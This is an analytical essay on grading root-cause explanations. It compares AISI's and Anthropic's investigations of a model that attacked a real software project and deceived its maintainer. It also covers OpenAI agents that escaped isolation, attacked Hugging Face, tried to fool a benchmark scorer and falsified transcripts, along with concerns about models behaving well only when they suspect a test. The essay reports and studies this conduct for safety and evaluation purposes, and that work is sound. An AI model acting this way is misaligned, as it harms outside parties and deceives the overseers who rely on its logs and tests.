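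AISI also examined the reasons that Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must control the maintainer. This argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it cited the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial. Anthropic had found the same odd inference in a different incident, when it investigated the malicious package on PyPI.

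AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning. It made invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them, and all of the invalid arguments supported carrying on. The second point is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real, so any argument that the maintainer was part of the exercise almost had to be a bad one, whereas good arguments were available for the correct conclusion. A fairer test would include a target that really was part of the exercise, to see whether the model argues just as badly when the convenient conclusion is true.

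### Anthropic's reruns

Anthropic replayed the same run from several points, and its results seem at first to conflict with AISI's. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include a remark about possible harm to real people. AISI had found that 16 pieces of evidence made no difference.

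The table puts the two sets of results in the order of the run.

| Point in the run | Change | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Anthropic | 83% began it |
| Before the attack | The model's own reasoning mentions possible harm to real people | Anthropic | 13% began it |
| About to submit the code | 16 pieces of information about the target | AISI | 100% continued |
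| About to submit the code | The same, with an order not to attack | AISI | 12% continued |
| Middle or late in the attack | None | Anthropic | 2% stopped |
| Middle or late in the attack | The transcript shows that the developers are real | Anthropic | 5% stopped |

Both groups found that evidence about the target hardly mattered once the attack was under way. Only Anthropic tested the period before the attack began, when a mention of harm made a large difference. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". But the early edit came sooner than the others and also changed what the model seemed to have thought, rather than what it had been shown. To separate the effects of these two differences, someone would have to add AISI's 16 facts early or put the worry about harm into the model's reasoning late.

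Anthropic acknowledges that its replays may not match the original environment, and the same is true of AISI's.

A scorer who had only one of these analyses could be badly misled. For example, an explainer might predict that Mythos 5 would have held back if it had considered the harm to real people. Anthropic's early replays support this and AISI's reruns seem to refute it, but the prediction is probably right for the start of the run and wrong for the end.

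### The accounts level by level

The next table compares the two accounts at the four levels of explanation. Anthropic's suggestion about the origin comes from its September investigation of the PyPI attack by the same model.

| Level | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Attacked a real project and deceived its maintainer | The same |
| Trigger | A hard task, sometimes with faulty instructions, and an open connection | Failure of the permitted methods, after faulty instructions made success very unlikely |
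| Mechanism | Reasoning that favours whatever lets the model finish its task | Momentum once the attack has begun |
| Origin | Training may have favoured convenient conclusions | Possibly too little training on impossible tasks |

The accounts agree on the symptom and largely on the trigger. AISI's August report also describes misbehaviour in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions were not necessary for it, though they may have made it more likely. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. That figure can't settle whether the faulty instructions made misbehaviour more likely, because the forbidden route was the one the designers had meant it to use. The attempts show a readiness to ignore restrictions,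 but ignoring this one would not have hurt an outsider.

The two groups describe the mechanism in different terms, but their ideas overlap. AISI found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as it went on, as one would expect if it was reasoning its way around an obstacle to a plan it had already adopted. From outside, this would also look like momentum. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the model admits that the target is real. It should then stop if bad arguments had permitted the attack, but carry on if it simply persists with whatever it has started. It usually carried on, which favours momentum, although momentum is closer to a description of this behaviour than an explanation of it.

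The explanation "motivated reasoning" would match AISI's account, and "momentum" would match Anthropic's. Neither would deserve a zero for failing to match the other account. A scorer could instead ask each explainer to predict the effect of a particular edit, since the two groups' measurements are easier to compare than their vocabulary.

Neither group has established the origin. AISI says its evidence on training is relatively indirect because it lacks information about how Anthropic trained the model.

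### Why did newer models do better?

Both groups found that newer Claude models attack much less often. Radar Digital reports that in Anthropic's replays, none of three newer models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and one used for internal research) started the attack more than 13% of the time. AISI built a second test with 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none of 300 runs for Opus 5.5.

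The groups differ on what this improvement means. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Both causes may be at work, but the difference matters because a model that behaves only when it suspects a test may be no safer in ordinary use.

AISI has some evidence for its concern. Mythos 5 wrote about a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models wrote about one much more often. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in any run, including any in which it didn't mention a test. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

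Models also differed in the reasons they gave for holding back. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also delivered no malicious code, but it too mostly cited obstacles. Two models can therefore both score zero even though one of them might attack if it became easier.

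Anthropic tries to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested even when it doesn't write this down. An investigator with tools that read the model's internals reviews transcripts from a general audit of its behaviour, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts rated 6 or higher was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

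Those percentages can't settle the disagreement about hacking tests because they come from other situations. The tools that produced them are also explainers, so a record that relied on the percentages would not be a fair test of similar tools.

Although a model that suspects it is being watched can look safer than it is, models can also misbehave more in a test because they think nothing in it is real. This can make them look more dangerous than they are. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of AISI's simulated exercises, but in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were made up. AISI therefore left this model out of its main analysis of the incident.

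For now, a scorer should not grade an explainer on why the newer models improved.

### How separate were the two analyses?

On its website, AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, and each group did design and run its own experiments. But according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they also shared and discussed their findings, and a few researchers at each organisation could read the same unredacted transcripts. Anthropic had blamed biased reasoning for the PyPI attack six weeks earlier in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which AISI cites. AISI's researchers therefore knew a leading explanation before they published their own. We can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion without it, though they may well have.

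The groups also relied on related tools. AISI ran its simulations with its own version of Petri, an auditing program that Anthropic had released. In those runs, Opus 5 simulated the outside world and classified the behavior of every model tested, including its own. Anthropic used a Claude model to invent the results of actions, and used language-model classifiers that it could not fully check by hand. If Claude models tend to overlook a certain kind of attack, both groups could have undercounted it. An explainer that runs on Claude might overlook it too, and all three would then agree.

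This probably matters little for a question such as whether Mythos 5 continued the attack, which is fairly easy to judge from its actions. It matters more when a classifier has to determine whether an argument is valid or whether a model seriously considered the harm it might do. AISI found explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model, and these figures could change if the classifier used a different definition of such reasoning.

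The groups' agreement is more credible because self-interest is unlikely to explain it. Each group accepted the part of the explanation that reflected badly on itself. AISI had written the faulty instructions and left the connection open, which gave it a reason to blame the model, but it admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic had a reason to blame the test because it had built the model, yet it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

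### The attack on Hugging Face

The second failure took place at OpenAI between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI wrote its own technical report on this failure. METR and Redwood Research published their outside investigation on August 26. Their report describes in unusual detail how the investigators worked, and much of that detail is relevant to whether the two reports can be used to check each other.

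OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigators would cover. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process, and its plans for repairs. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions about how the agents behaved and worked together, but their findings don't explain what in training made the agents so ready to cheat.

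The evidence also came from OpenAI, which gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. The investigators originally planned to spend two days on the premises. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back in early August. They noted in their second report that material was missing, and OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

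The extra visits corrected at least one mistake. The agents' messages often contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators first thought was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. An explainer that correctly identified PHASEONE as an agent at the start of August would have contradicted the outside investigators.

The investigators concluded that the agents that attacked the website seemed mainly to want to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, and they had already found a way to work out the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The explanation "they wanted to steal the answers" would therefore be plausible but conflict with this record.

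This conclusion rests partly on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. The evidence is stronger here because the messages were working instructions and requests between agents rather than remarks about their own beliefs. The investigators could also see how the agents had spent their time before the attack, and most message board activity had gone into projects to fool the scorer.

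### Two reports, one set of logs

OpenAI's report drew in part on findings from the outside investigators, METR and Redwood. They did not see the report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Where the two documents agree, OpenAI may therefore simply have accepted what METR and Redwood told it. A scorer who counted this agreement as two confirmations could be counting the same work twice.

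Both groups also relied on logs that were not entirely reliable. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. If that rate holds for all 1,300, about 90 transcripts contain something false. The falsified passages they saw were all minor, so they are unlikely to have affected the main conclusions about who took part and what they were trying to do. But such passages could matter a lot for an explainer that has to name the exact step at which one agent's run went wrong. An unnoticed false entry would lead OpenAI, the outsiders and the explainer into the same error.

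Hugging Face has its own evidence because, as the victim of the break-in, it can examine its servers. If agents falsified their transcripts at OpenAI, that would not have changed Hugging Face's records. Those records could confirm what happened and when, but they would reveal little about why.

### Can a company's guests be independent?

One objection to this investigation is that OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, had too much control over it. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The private report contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the authors paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the authors made changes in response.

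METR's answer is partly that it disclosed all of this. It took no payment but accepted free API credits, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. METR states at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It nevertheless stands by its substantive conclusions.

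The statement about redactions deserves some weight, because a false statement would damage METR's reputation. But it covers only what OpenAI removed from the text, not evidence the investigators never received, and they acknowledge that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. For a scorer, the comments on emphasis are a bigger problem than the comments on tone. An answer key needs a report's facts and causes rather than its degree of alarm, and a cause that moves from the summary to a footnote may be left out of the key.

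### When AI reads the evidence

Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. METR's investigators write that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The credits suggest that OpenAI's own models did at least some of this reading.

When investigators delegate work to an AI agent, it can introduce errors they never see. The agent may skip files, as when Anthropic's first search missed a batch of its own transcripts. It may also misjudge what it reads. METR used a classifier to sort the agents' messages by purpose and found it especially unreliable at telling two kinds of cheating apart, so it merged the two categories. The merged classification is less detailed but more trustworthy, and a scorer should not expect an explainer to draw a distinction that the investigators dropped.

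People can put an upper limit on the rate of such errors by checking a random sample of the agent's judgements themselves. If they check 100 and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%, by the same arithmetic as for clean sessions after a repair. The sample doesn't cover transcripts that the agent never opened.

Errors shared by the record and the explainer are more dangerous for an answer key, because agreement hides them. If the marketplace had used an AI agent to read its refund transcripts and write the postmortem, the agent might have blamed the empty results from the order-lookup tool, as the support engineer did. An explainer built on the same model could easily make the same mistake, even without seeing the postmortem, and its wrong answer would then receive full marks.

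Hiding the explainer's output from the investigators would not prevent this, so an evaluator also needs to know which models helped write the record and which findings a person confirmed. AISI names Opus 5 as its simulator and classifier, so an evaluator testing a Claude-based explainer on the GitHub incident would at least know which parts of the record to treat with caution. The evaluator could, for example, score only the facts that AISI's staff established by reading the logs themselves, or have another company's model reclassify the reruns.

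### METR's next investigations

METR has also agreed to investigate the incidents at Anthropic, including the PyPI attack, on terms in some ways better than those at OpenAI. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Access to employees could help METR establish the origin of the behaviour, which neither AISI nor the investigators at OpenAI could do.

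AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR too. This would make METR the third group to examine the attack on the GitHub project, and the first that neither built the model nor ran the test. But METR's staff can now read both earlier accounts, and may then find it hard to read the transcripts without thinking of momentum or motivated reasoning. They could reduce this by having someone who has read neither account study the transcripts first and write a dated list of likely causes.

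## What happened when automated root-cause analysis was graded against engineers' reports?

Companies that run cloud services have compared automated explanations with engineers' reports for several years. When an email or storage service breaks, an on-call engineer finds the cause, repairs the service and records the cause and the repair in a database. A large operator collects thousands of these records. Researchers can then give a language model what people knew when an incident began and check whether it identifies the recorded cause.

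### Microsoft's incident database

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. The researchers gave each model the title and summary available when an incident was opened, then compared its answer with the root cause that engineers entered later. They trained the models on older incidents and tested them on newer ones.

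The database of 123,953 root causes needed a lot of cleaning. One severe outage can trigger hundreds of reports with the same cause, so the researchers removed exact duplicates, which left 57,520. They then dropped causes longer than 100 tokens, about 27% of the total, because these were hard for models to produce and for people to judge. A long entry may well describe several conditions that combined, so this step probably made the remaining causes look simpler than the incidents were. Finally, they read the 3,000 causes in the test set and discarded 379 that contained nothing useful, such as a bare link to another document.

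They scored the models with six measures of text similarity. One of these, BLEU-4, scores a prediction from 0 to 100 based on how many sequences of one to four words it shares with the reference. They also interviewed 25 engineers who had resolved incidents in the test set and asked them to rate the correctness of the models' suggestions from 1 to 5.

| Model | BLEU-4 | Distinct answers, as a share of all answers | Engineers' rating |
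|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 4.21 | 6% | 1.56 |
| CodeBERT | 3.38 | 17% | 1.72 |
| Curie | 3.40 | 99.7% | 2.40 |
| Codex | 3.44 | 99.7% | 2.40 |
| Davinci | 3.34 | 98.7% | 2.88 |
| Code-davinci-002 | 4.24 | 99.7% | 2.56 |

Engineers rated Davinci highest, even though it had the lowest BLEU-4 score. RoBERTa, a model less than a thousandth of Davinci's size, had nearly the highest BLEU-4 score but the lowest rating from the engineers. It gave only 160 different answers for 2,621 incidents. A stock phrase such as "There is a bug in the code" raises the BLEU-4 score because it shares words with many real causes, even though it doesn't explain the incident.

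The gap in the ratings is partly due to how the interviews were run, because engineers picked the best of five suggestions from each OpenAI model but had only one each from RoBERTa and CodeBERT. Even so, several engineers complained that the smaller models' answers were generic, which fits the count of distinct answers. Across the comparisons, the correlation between text similarity and the engineers' ratings ranged from −0.42 to +0.62. With 25 ratings, a correlation between about −0.4 and +0.4 could easily be chance, so the study doesn't prove that text similarity is useless, but it gives little reason to rely on it.

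The engineers knew more about the incidents than was recorded in the database. One was impressed that a model had found a cause that the engineer's own team discovered only during the postmortem. But the engineers were judging answers against their own diagnoses, so if they had misdiagnosed an incident, they would probably have given a correct suggestion a low rating. Some could no longer clearly remember incidents from two months earlier.

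### Recognising a familiar fault

A fixed list of causes makes scoring much easier. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) used 653 incidents from one year of a Microsoft email service. On-call engineers had assigned each incident to a category, such as "HubPortExhaustion" for a machine that had run out of network ports. Their system, RCACopilot, collects logs and measurements, has GPT-4 summarise them, and retrieves five similar past incidents from different categories. GPT-4 then chooses the one with the same cause, or answers that none fits.

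RCACopilot's F1 score was 0.766 when every incident was weighted equally, but 0.533 when every category of cause was. F1 combines how many of the system's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds, and its maximum is 1. The lower second score means that RCACopilot did worse on rare causes, where an engineer is most likely to need help. About a quarter of the incidents had a cause that was new to the team.

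Much of RCACopilot's success probably comes from recognising repeat incidents. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days, and one category came back 11 times in 15 days. Without past incidents in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.026. It may have described the right cause in words that differed from the team's label, so the low score doesn't mean that it misunderstood nearly every failure.

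One case shows that it can be hard to tell whether two labels mean the same thing. RCACopilot called a new kind of incident "I/O Bottleneck", and engineers later labelled it "DiskFull". Chen and colleagues consider these closely aligned, which seems generous. A full disk causes input and output errors, so RCACopilot had named something close to the symptom. An engineer who took "bottleneck" literally might look for overloaded hardware when the remedy was to free some disk space.

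### CloudIR-Bench

Microsoft can't share its incident data, so other researchers can't check these results. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) offers a public alternative, built from the reports that cloud companies publish after an incident.

The researchers began with nine systems. They dropped CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud because most of their reports described causes and repairs in too little detail. They also dropped Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reports, though these were thorough. That left Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The researchers copied the reports from the companies' websites, removed duplicates, and used keywords and then manual review to discard reports without a usable cause or repair.

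The final collection has 950 reports, 911 of which include a root cause. Atlassian contributed 429, more than twice as many as any other system. Well-documented incidents were more likely to be included, as with linked bugs in open-source projects.

Two annotators with software experience marked the passages in every report that gave the summary, the cause and the repair. Because the companies wrote these reports after solving the problem, some summaries contained sentences that revealed the answer. The annotators deleted those sentences before the summaries went to the models.

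One published example is a Gmail failure from April 2022, when some emails arrived late and Google's servers rejected others. The first half of the reference cause describes a configuration change that affected how Gmail handles traffic. The second half describes the delays and rejections, almost word for word as in the description of the incident's impact. The models receive that description as part of their input, so they can match half of the reference answer by repeating the symptoms.

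Tran and colleagues warn that the labels reflect "what engineers choose to document under operational and disclosure constraints". In the same example, for instance, Google doesn't identify the setting it changed, so we can't use the reference answer to check whether an explainer has named the right one.

### What the annotators agreed on

Tran and colleagues measured how consistently the annotators worked with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two people with the agreement to be expected by chance:

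*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items they agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on if each labelled at random but used each label as often as before. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose two people read the same 100 sentences and each marks 20 as stating a cause. If they chose at random, they would on average both mark 4 and both skip 64, agreeing on 68. If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. This is lower than the raw agreement of 90% because most of that agreement comes from sentences that almost anyone would skip.

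The annotators' agreement on the summary, cause and repair, measured by kappa, was 0.89 to 0.91 for Azure, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian. The lower figures apply to 60% of the collection (573 of 950 reports), though Tran and colleagues describe the agreement as strong overall. The annotators settled their differences by discussion, which produced a single answer for each report but did not make the original wording any clearer.

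A high kappa also doesn't mean the causes are correct. The annotators agreed on which words in a report stated the cause, and neither had worked on the incident. Two careful readers of Anthropic's July report would have agreed that it gave an operational failure as the cause, and their kappa would have been just as high after Anthropic withdrew that interpretation.

### The scores

The benchmark covers eight language models, none of which was among the strongest by late 2026. GPT-4.1 first shortened each report's summary, and every model then predicted the cause from the report's title and the shortened summary.

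Tran and colleagues used BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. METEOR matches single words, and also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word. BERTScore compares words using the numbers a language model assigns to them, so a paraphrase can score well. All four metrics run from 0 to 100. The table averages each model's scores for its top-ranked answer over the five systems, weighting each system equally.

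| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 19.3 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.2 | 11.7 | 19.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.8 | 13.2 | 18.6 | 80.2 |
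| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 78.0 |

It would be hard to choose a model from these numbers. The best and worst models differ by three points on BERTScore. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, matches or beats GPT-5.2 on every metric, but it is hard to believe that it diagnoses faults at least as well.

The BLEU-4 scores are the least trustworthy. For most models, Tran and colleagues report a lower score for the best of the five top-ranked answers than for the first answer alone. GPT-5.2's score on Azure, for example, falls from 1.57 to 0.55. The best of the five can't score lower than the first, which is one of them, so the calculation or its description must contain an error.

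The researchers then checked by hand 375 causes that three of the models had predicted for 25 randomly chosen incidents from each system. They judged 99 (26.4%) correct. Of these, only seven matched the reference precisely, while 90 had the right meaning but lacked details and two combined the right cause with a factual error.

The automatic scores look even less useful on this sample of 125 incidents. Human graders judged GPT-4.1 right on 34 of them, the DeepSeek model on 33 and Qwen3-32B on 32, yet the METEOR scores of GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek model are four points apart.

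In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases because Google had changed the configuration of a load balancer, a system that spreads requests across servers. The model's answer was a failure of the upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This was wrong but still scored well. Tran and colleagues explain that many reports state a cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B is the underlying fault. Models tend to copy A from the summary and guess at B.

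The models probably couldn't have done better in many cases. They had no logs, and nothing about a failed upload points to a load balancer. The 26.4% accuracy therefore partly measures how often the symptoms reveal the cause. Often the honest answer would have been that the cause couldn't be determined, but the grading counted that answer as incorrect. The models gave it in only 16 of the 375 cases.

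Past incidents helped less here than at Microsoft. Tran and colleagues set aside 70% of each system's reports as examples and gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar ones for each incident in the remaining 30%. On Azure, its BERTScore was 82.4 with these examples and 81.7 on the full set without them. One likely reason is that public reports cover unusual outages, while an internal database contains many small faults that recur within weeks.

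### Could the models have remembered the answers?

All these reports were on public websites, so the models may have been trained on them. Tran and colleagues accept this, but argue that most answers probably didn't come from memorized reports, because the scores were low.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can score low on average and still get many of its correct answers from memory. If a model remembered the causes of 15% of the incidents and worked out 13% of the others, it would be right about 26% of the time, as these models were, and more than half of its correct answers would come from memory.

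The shortage of precise answers is better evidence for the researchers' view. A model that had memorised a report would often give details, such as which component Google had reconfigured, yet only 7 of 375 answers were precise. But a model might have memorised only the gist of a report. It would then give correct answers without much detail, and 90 of the 99 correct answers were of this kind.

Every report has a date, so the dataset allows a more direct test of whether a model is relying on memory. If a model did much better on incidents from before its training ended than on equally difficult later ones, memory would be the obvious explanation. Both Google failures described here happened in 2022, long before GPT-4.1 finished training.

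### Benchmarks that don't need an engineer's report

Many researchers test methods on faults they introduce on purpose instead of using written reports. They record the system's telemetry (the logs, measurements and request histories that software produces as it runs) and check whether a method can find the fault. *RCAEval* (2024) contains 735 failures of 11 types from three systems made up of many small services. *OpenRCA* has 335 failures from three business systems, with 68 GB of telemetry. To solve a case, a model may have to identify which component failed, why it failed, and when the failure began, to within a minute.

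At first, the best model solved about 11% of the cases, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). More recently, in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran OpenRCA's own agent on GPT-5.2, and it solved 11% to 29%, depending on the dataset. They also had a model study past failures in one deployment and write rules for telling faults apart. In a second deployment of the same software, these rules raised their own system's success rate from 14% to 36%.

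In the same study, Gopal and Krishnan also ran a smaller experiment on one of their system's instructions, which was to prefer the earliest anomaly because a cause comes before its effects. When they deleted this instruction, the success rate rose from 14% to 24%, and the typical error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect that faults follow one another so closely in the data that each half-hour window opens with disturbances left over from the previous fault, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, OpenRCA penalises reasoning that would work well on an isolated failure.

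Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* makes the broader complaint that the data don't always contain enough evidence to identify the labelled cause. Traversal has a commercial interest in the subject, and Gopal and Krishnan's results only partly support the complaint. They found unusual readings from the labelled component in 69 of 70 cases, but they knew which component to check, and an unusual reading from one component doesn't rule out the others. None of this proves that a particular label is wrong.

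Other researchers think such benchmarks have been too easy. Fang, Zhang and colleagues call them "oversimplified" in the subtitle of *An Empirical Study of SOTA RCA Models* (2025). According to *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one reason is that older datasets label the root cause but not the path from it to the symptom, so a method can succeed by matching patterns. Fang, Yang and colleagues know which fault they introduced, so they can reconstruct that path and check each step. Wang, Yu and colleagues' *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also assesses the process of diagnosis.

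According to *DataTrace* (2026), OpenRCA 2.0 found that a large share of correct answers were not properly supported by the evidence. *DataTrace* also cites a study of coding agents in which between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, reached a working repair by chaotic or unverified means. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) lists fabricated evidence as a reasoning failure, in which a model refers to an alert or log entry that doesn't exist. Grading against an engineers' report that gives only the cause can't detect any of these problems, because a lucky guess and a sound diagnosis can name the same cause.

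A test set dominated by one cause can also hide an explainer's tendency to give that cause for almost every case. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) asked four small language models why a sensor reading in a simulated plant had gone wrong. The cause could be a change in the process, a failed instrument, or corruption of the value on its way to the operator. Given only the readings, one model gave instrument failure as the cause in 258 of 260 incidents. It was right about 98 of the 100 instrument faults and wrong about all 160 other incidents. It would have scored 98% on a benchmark made up only of instrument faults. An explainer that attributed every odd habit of an AI model to a badly designed reward could also score well if that was the cause given in most published postmortems.

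Klymenko also tested whether mechanical checks could make explanations trustworthy. Conventional detection software chose the cause, a language model described it, and the checks tested whether the text named that cause and took all its numbers from the evidence. The models' text passed in 1,296 of 1,300 attempts. But the software had chosen the wrong cause in 26 of the 260 incidents, and the accepted explanations for those incidents repeated the mistake.

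Some benchmarks don't grade the cause that a model gives. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) is presented as a benchmark for root-cause analysis. Models read five lines of a log, decide whether the lines are abnormal, and write a sentence about the cause, but the published scores cover only the decision.

Average scores can also mislead people choosing a method. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, repeatedly left out one system, picked the method that did best on the others, and tested it on the system left out. The chosen method was the worse one on up to 5 of 11 systems, in one case by 24.8 percentage points. An explainer that does well on one company's records may therefore do badly on another's.

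### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. People read the log of each failure and recorded which agent was responsible, at which step it made the decisive mistake, and why. When tested against these labels, the best automated method of 2025 seldom found the decisive step.

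The decisive step is hard to label from the log alone, because the reader has to guess what would have happened if that step had gone differently. Suppose the refund assistant's lookup returns nothing at step 3, the assistant reads the sentence about the supervisor at step 5, and it pays at step 7. One reader might choose step 3, because a working lookup would have shown that the buyer never ordered the lamp. Another might choose step 5. They could settle the question by repairing the lookup and running the case again. If the assistant still paid, step 3 was not decisive.

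Even experienced engineers disagree about judgements of this kind. Gopal and Krishnan asked two of them to examine 30 judgements about their diagnostic agent's answers and decide whether the evidence for each correct answer had been available to the agent or missing from the data. Both engineers knew the correct answer, and the agreement between them had a kappa of 0.625. GPT-5.2 had labelled the same cases, and its labels agreed more closely with each engineer's, with kappas of 0.704 and 0.920.

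Thirty judgements are too few for precise figures, and GPT-5.2's agreement with people doesn't show that it is a reliable judge here. The agent it assessed also ran on GPT-5.2, so it may have missed the same errors the agent did. Still, if two specialists who could see the answer differ this much, a scorer should hesitate to count every departure from one person's label as an error.

### When a repair confirms the cause

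Cloud engineers can often reverse the supposed cause of a failure within minutes, which gives them a great advantage over people who investigate AI models. For example, Google rolled back the configuration change that had delayed Gmail and restored the service for all users in 65 minutes. If nothing else changed at the same time, the recovery is good evidence that the reported cause is correct.

Some rollbacks are weaker evidence of the cause. To end the failure with support cases, Google reversed the change to the load balancer but also switched off file attachments, which would have stopped the failed uploads whatever the cause. If attachments worked once Google turned them back on, that would confirm the load balancer change was the cause.

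An evaluator could reasonably use the same method for faults in the software around an AI model, because records of these faults are much like cloud incident reports. For example, when Anthropic suspected that its word limits were harming Claude Code, its engineers could remove the limits and measure the difference.

Engineers can seldom undo just one suspected cause of a disposition that a model learned in training. Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, reverses every change at once. Retraining the model without the suspected cause is far more expensive, and the result may still be hard to interpret, as Rosser and Lee found when they removed suspect training examples.

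Cloud engineers can often measure the mechanism behind a failure as well. In one of the port failures at Microsoft, the diagnostic output listed 15,276 open network sockets, 14,923 of which belonged to a single program, so anyone who doubted the diagnosis could check it against those counts. AISI and Anthropic had no comparable measurement of "motivated reasoning" or "momentum" and had to infer both from what Mythos 5 wrote and did.

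## How can an explanation be matched to a record fairly?

According to the marketplace's postmortem, the failure came from an export fault that pasted supervisors' notes into customers' messages. Suppose one explainer answers that "the training data mixed up who was speaking", and another that "the export left supervisors' notes out of customers' messages". The first answer is right, but it shares far fewer words with the postmortem than the second, which is wrong. A fair procedure has to accept the first and reject the second, and much of the work comes before anyone compares either answer with the postmortem.

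### Choosing incidents and hiding the answer

An evaluator should choose incidents by a rule fixed in advance, such as every postmortem that five named companies publish between January and June and that states a cause. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to drop an incident after the explainer does badly on it. The rule also determines what the score means. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested an automated explainer on 12 past failures of Volvo's driverless mining trucks, chosen to be as varied as possible. This shows how the explainer handles different faults, but they acknowledge that the 12 can't represent truck failures in general. Success on nine of them would therefore not mean that the explainer can explain three quarters of all truck failures.

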